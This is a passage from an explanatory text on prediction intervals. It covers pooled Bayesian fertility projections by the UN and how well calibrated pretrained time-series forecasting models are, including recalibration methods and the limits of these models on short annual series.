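The spread b is an estimate, and with 20 countries, an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a true spread from about 0.2 to 0.9, which spans most of the table. The 95% coverage is also an average over the group. With b = 0.5, the interval covers about 97% of outcomes for a country whose true rate is the group average of 1.5, but 89% if the true rate is 2.5 and 79% if it is 3.0. Shrinkage lowers coverage most for the countries that differ most from the rest, and a short record isn't enough to tell whether a country is one of them.

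Neighbouring economies also share shocks. If growth slows unexpectedly everywhere, the forecasts for 20 countries will all be too high. In the 113-country growth model of Müller and colleagues, the worldwide growth rate drifts over time, which kept the prediction interval for the United States wide despite the data from other countries.

### Birth rates in 159 countries

Population forecasters use the same idea on a larger scale. The United Nations long published low and high variants around its central projection, which it computed by lowering or raising the fertility rate by half a child per woman. According to *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections*, by Alkema, Gerland and colleagues, the UN issued its first official probabilistic projections for all countries in July 2014.

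*Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes the method behind the UN's projections. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. In most countries it has fallen from a high level, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. The curve for this decline has five parameters, but most countries have at most 12 five-year observations to estimate them from, so fitting each country alone gives unstable results.

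The remedy is a hierarchical model, which has one layer for each country and another for the group. It works as follows:

1. Treat each country's five parameters as draws from a "world" distribution, and estimate that distribution and the parameters of all the countries together. Countries with little information of their own move furthest towards the world pattern.
2. Draw a set of parameters from the posterior distribution, and simulate the country's fertility to 2100 with a random error in each period.
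3. Simulate life expectancy in a similar way, and use both to work out births and deaths by age, which give a future population.
4. Repeat 2,000 times, and read the interval from the quantiles.

The 80% interval for Egypt's population in 2100 is 96 to 184 million. The 159 countries exclude 38 with generalized HIV epidemics, because their mortality patterns are so different. The forecasters had to make this judgement about similarity before fitting anything.

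The model has less data to support it once fertility has finished falling. By 2010, only 21 countries had entered what the model treats as a recovery, and 19 of them were European. Raftery and colleagues pooled these countries' 54 five-year observations to fit a single AR(1) with a mean of 2.1 children, a φ of 0.89 and shocks with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a country in this phase has a rate of 1.4, the central forecast for 15 years later is 1.6, and the 80% interval is 1.4 to 1.8. Under the model, the chance that fertility will be below 1.4 by then is only about 9%.

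### How the population intervals performed

Raftery and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to data for 1950 to 1990 and projecting the next 20 years, and they describe the intervals as "reasonably well calibrated". *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values in Probabilistic Projections* (Liu and Raftery, 2018) later found that the method's intervals covered somewhat less than their nominal level. The method had treated past fertility rates as known, although many come from surveys. When Liu and Raftery added a layer for the bias and error of each data source, coverage came close to nominal, and the intervals widened most for countries that rely on surveys.

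Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, re-estimated the UN's fertility model on data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006, and each time forecast 15 years ahead for 144 populations. Overall, the intervals' coverage was close to the stated levels. But where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman, 19.6% of outcomes fell below the 80% intervals, almost twice the 10% expected. For populations that started below 1.5, the central forecasts were also too high, by 0.08 children on average.

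The pooled evidence had come mostly from recoveries in European fertility, many of which did not last. Of the 55 populations whose fertility rate had fallen below 1.5 by 2006, more than half now have a rate at or below their lowest level up to that year. In this case, the other series were similar only for a while.

Ciganda and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the pooled histories of 230 countries and territories. It makes each forecast from only 12 consecutive annual values, with no information about which country they come from. Its interval scores were 6% to 7% better than those of the UN's model, and its point forecasts were about as accurate. A pooled regression that used only the current fertility rate and its three latest annual changes did nearly as well as the network, while a trend fitted to each country separately did much worse. Pooling therefore seems to have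 mattered more than the neural network.

Neither approach predicted events without precedent in the data. In 2006, fertility was below 1.2 in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea. The network, the regression and the UN's model all predicted a rise, but fertility fell in all four.

### How pretrained models produce intervals

Pretrained forecasting models extend pooling to large collections of series from many fields. Developers train a neural network on such a collection, and a forecaster then gives it the recent values of a new series, called the context. The network forecasts the new series without refitting, so the training collection serves as the group. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, trace this approach to models trained across many series, which did well in the M4 and M5 competitions.

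*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* groups the models by how they represent uncertainty:

- Lag-Llama and the first Moirai models output the parameters of a probability density for each future period, such as a t distribution. The forecaster calculates quantiles from the density or simulates from it.
- Chronos-T5 divides the possible values into 4,096 bins and outputs a probability for each bin. It draws a value, adds it to the series and repeats, which gives a simulated path. The quantiles come from many such paths.
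- Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, TiRex and Moirai 2.0 output the quantiles directly, after training with the pinball loss.
- Sundial generates whole future paths from random noise, and the forecaster sorts their values at each date.

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) reports that most new models output quantiles directly because this is simpler and takes less computation than sampling. These quantiles apply to each date separately, so they do not give a band for the whole path.

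Many models also output only the deciles, from the 10% to the 90% quantile, so the widest interval they can give is an 80% interval. A 90% interval needs the 5% and 95% quantiles, and a 95% interval needs the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. The model that Meyer and colleagues built outputs just five quantiles, again from 10% to 90%, and they note that it was not trained to predict any beyond them.

A forecaster can extrapolate from an 80% interval to a 95% interval by assuming a shape for the tails. Under a normal distribution, the limits of the 95% interval lie 1.53 times as far from the centre as those of the 80% interval. But if the errors follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the 80% interval is exactly right, an interval widened by this factor covers about 92% of outcomes instead of 95%.

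Some models, such as Chronos-2, can forecast more extreme quantiles, from 1% to 99%. But across 42 datasets, the share of outcomes below Chronos-2's 5% quantile differed from 5% by an average of 3.3 percentage points, a large error for a 5% tail.

### Tests on six datasets

Adler and colleagues compared five pretrained models with the baselines ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network they trained separately on each dataset. All the models forecast 64 steps ahead. The table shows the probabilistic calibration error at the nine deciles, where 0 is perfect and values below 0.05 are good.

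| Data | Observations per series | Five pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 13,000 | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Crime reports, daily | 6,574 | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Store sales, daily | 1,912 | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 1,686 | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate, every second | 744 | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
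| Patent applications, monthly | 408 | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

Except on patents, the pretrained models scored close to or below 0.05, and their intervals were not consistently too wide or too narrow. But the comparison with ARIMA probably overstates their advantage. ARIMA's intervals were about twice as wide as necessary on an artificial series of pure noise, which it should handle almost perfectly. Automatic ARIMA intervals did much better in Sabashvili's tests on monthly sales, so this baseline may have been set up poorly.

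The patent counts most resemble an economic record. They are monthly, each value depends mainly on the one or two before it, and the models had only 128 months of data to forecast more than five years ahead. Every model's intervals were too narrow. The pretrained models' median forecasts missed by 11 to 21 times the typical month-to-month change.

Many models can produce only a limited number of steps at once, so for longer forecasts they add their own output to the context and continue from there. Adding only the median treats it as an observed value and loses the uncertainty around it. Over 256 steps, all the models that fed their forecasts back gave intervals that were too narrow. Feeding back many simulated paths reduced the problem, as did producing more steps at a time.

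### Errors that cancel, and what recalibration repairs

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reports less reassuring results from a larger test covering 14 models and 55 datasets. Pooled calibration error, averaged over datasets, ranged from 0.048 to 0.147 across models. Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes.

Pooling across horizons hid much of the calibration error, as the section on checking calibration explained. In an extreme case, one Moirai model's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of only 0.008, because coverage errors of up to 38 percentage points at particular hours of the day cancelled out. When the error was calculated separately at each horizon, it averaged 0.098. On the datasets with both short and long tasks, the error at the worst horizon rose from 0.13 to 0.30 as the average task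 length grew from 49 to 737 steps.

Recalibration, the relabelling of quantiles described earlier, can correct part of the error. The researchers' main version, isotonic recalibration, uses the observed shares as the new labels. They fitted it on the earliest 20% of the forecasts for each dataset and tested it on the rest. The horizon-wise error improved for 62% of model–dataset pairs, and the models that had been worst improved most. In one case, 90% intervals from Chronos-2 for daily traffic data covered 77% of outcomes before recalibration and 91% after.

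On average, recalibration cut the pooled error by 37% and the horizon-wise error by 19%. Recalibrating on forecasts drawn at random from the whole period cut the pooled error by 67%, but that test is easier than real forecasting because it uses outcomes a forecaster would not yet know. The difference suggests that the models' errors changed over time.

Relabelling also works poorly beyond the levels used to fit it. When the researchers fitted the isotonic method on deciles only and applied it to the 1% quantile, the coverage error rose from 0.077 to 0.103. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to the coverage at the deciles and can extend it into the tails, cut the error to 0.039.

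Intervals that are the right width on average can still be too narrow or too wide in particular periods. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, looked at 80% intervals from three pretrained models for daily bike rentals. Errors were larger in summer, when demand peaks, and coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts sometimes fell below 60%. Their correction fits a volatility model to the past errors and widens the intervals after large ones. It gave steadier coverage than conformal methods on four datasets, but it needs a long record of past errors to estimate the volatility.

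### From hourly data to forty annual figures

These results carry over poorly to a record of 40 annual figures. Adler and colleagues' shortest series has 408 observations, and their shortest context has 128. Meyer and colleagues' model reads a series in blocks of 32 values, so 40 years would fill one block and a quarter of another. They report that GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks, has only one yearly task and one quarterly task. A model's rank on that benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of how well it forecasts yearly series.

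The fertility network shows that 12 annual values can be enough context when the training series are similar in kind to the new one. Smyl's M4 entry, which learned from many series at once, also had nearly exact average coverage on yearly data. But a general pretrained model has learned mostly from other kinds of series, and the forecaster cannot choose which of those series to treat as similar.

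Testing such a model on a well-known series is also hard. In a rolling-origin test, the forecaster hides the later years, but the model's training data may include those years, or the same years for neighbouring countries. Ciganda and colleagues avoided this by retraining their network from scratch at each past date, which few users could do with a large pretrained model. Overlap doesn't always improve the results. Of the five models that Adler and colleagues tested, the two whose training data included the store sales dataset had the largest calibration errors on it. But one dataset is too little evidence to dismiss the risk.

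Like other methods that rely on past errors, recalibration is short of data. After a 20-year start, the growth series gives 20 one-year forecasts. The earliest 20% of these is four forecasts, too few to estimate how often outcomes fall below a 10% quantile. Twenty similar countries would supply 400 one-year forecasts, but because the countries share recessions, these would carry much less information than 400 independent forecasts.

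For the growth series, explicit shrinkage is the better way to use data from other countries, because anyone can see and change the group and the assumed spread. A pretrained model can still serve as a check on the forecasts for the next year or two. The random walk with estimated drift gives an 80% interval of about −2.0 to 6.0 log points for next year's growth. If the pretrained model's 80% interval is half as wide, the forecaster should look for a reason in the recent data before trusting it.
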